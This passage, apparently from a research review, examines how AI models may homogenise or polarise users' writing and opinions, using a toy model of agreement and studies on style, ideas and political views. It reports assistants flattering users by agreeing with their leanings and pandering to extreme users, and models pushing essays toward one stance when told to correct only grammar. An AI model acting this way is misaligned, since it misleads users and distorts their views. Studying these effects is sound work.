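| 2/3 | −0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −1.01 | 0.07 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

At a share of 0.5, users grow more alike, but with continued use they would all end up at 0.4, twice as far from neutral as the assistant's own default. Moderate agreement can therefore produce the result seen in the lock-in simulations, where people converged on a more extreme view. At a share of 0.8, users above −0.2 move in favour and users below it move against, so the mild opponent at −0.1 comes to be in favour, while the firmer one at −0.5 becomes more opposed.

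At high levels of agreement, the model can produce impossible results, such as a view of 1.69 on a scale that ends at 1, because nothing limits how strong a view can become. The model also covers only one question, so it cannot represent an assistant that agrees with someone on taxes and gives its default answer on vaccines. It uses the same share of agreement for everyone, although assistants yield more often when users push back.

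The assumption that the step size is constant matters most. If the step size instead started at 0.30 and halved after every exchange, as some results from the repeated-use trials suggest, the gap between people would shrink only to 0.86 times its original size at a share of 0.5 and grow only to 1.12 times at a share of 0.8, however long the conversation lasted.

### Writing and ideas

The evidence that users grow alike is strongest for writing style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles and political speeches. When language models polished people's writing, the core content stayed the same, but variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variability in published writing dropped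 sharply when ChatGPT appeared and kept falling as use spread. The polished texts also revealed less about their writers' personal traits.

People's ideas also become more alike, though less so. *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026) describes a combined analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 19 studies of people creating things with AI, which found a small but statistically significant increase in how similar the results were. It also describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which 293 people wrote short stories. Readers rated stories by people who could see up to five AI-generated ideas as 8.1% more novel than stories by people working alone, but the stories in the AI group were more like one another. The help benefits individual writers, and the loss of variety is noticeable only to someone who reads many of the stories.

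Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in brainstorming. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking* (2026), they attribute it to the model proposing similar ideas to different users. The paper also notes that most studies of this kind compare text written by AI alone with text written by people alone, which does not show what happens when the two work together.

Defaults can also spread one group's habits to another. 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports on a study of Indian and American participants who wrote with AI suggestions. Writing became more alike within each country, and the Indian participants' phrasing moved toward American usage. 刘 also gives the counter-argument that people want to be distinctive and that some now avoid words that sound like AI. That would work like repulsion, but it would push people away from the assistant's style rather than from one another's views.

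How people use an assistant affects how alike their writing becomes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a language model to use as they liked. Heavy users' essays clustered together in meaning, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. The essays of people who used the model lightly or not at all were as varied as those written without AI.

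The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let the model write, which would make heavy users' essays more neutral even if the model changed nobody's mind. The study also measured the positions taken in the essays, and a person can submit a neutral essay while still holding a strong opinion.

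A second test avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' changes were small and went in many directions. The models' changes were larger and all went in much the same direction, often toward supporting self-driving cars, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

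### Opinions and choices

Evidence about what people think and choose is more limited and harder to interpret. The closest test of the small model is the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which a chat with a mildly sycophantic assistant moved people away from their initial leanings. The two sides moved by similar amounts, closing about a fifth of the gap between them, and the gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only sign of people growing apart was in how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, and it was borderline.

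With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the gap hardly changed compared with no chat. If we treat the share of supporting arguments as the share of agreement in the small model, the threshold is around 77%, which implies that agreement pushes people apart about 0.3 times as hard as the rest of the conversation pulls them together. This estimate is crude because supporting arguments are not the same as agreement. The experiment also didn't test an assistant agreeable enough to widen the gap.

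Autocomplete can shift opinions in a common direction without any conversation. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that even ignored suggestions nudged people's views. If everyone's suggestions lean the same way, the average view moves that way, but people become more alike only if those who disagree with the suggestions move further than those who already agree.

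Two studies of political conversations seem to conflict. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times analysis by Burn-Murdoch, found that all the major chatbots steered conversations away from extreme positions and toward moderate, expert-aligned ones. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations, and most strongly with extreme users. Neither study measured whether people later changed their minds, and the users in *AI Pandering* were language models playing political characters.

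If both findings hold for real people, an assistant agrees more often with users whose views are more extreme. Moderates would then mostly get default answers and grow more alike, while people with extreme views might become more extreme. The average distance between users' views could stay the same while both happened, so a single measure of polarisation might not show either change.

A randomised trial could directly compare the spread of opinions in a group with an assistant and a group without one. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 700 people per group would be enough to detect a 10% fall in their standard deviation. Sourati and colleagues' figures for writing complexity correspond to falls of 11–29%, so a trial of that size would probably show whether opinions are converging as much as style.
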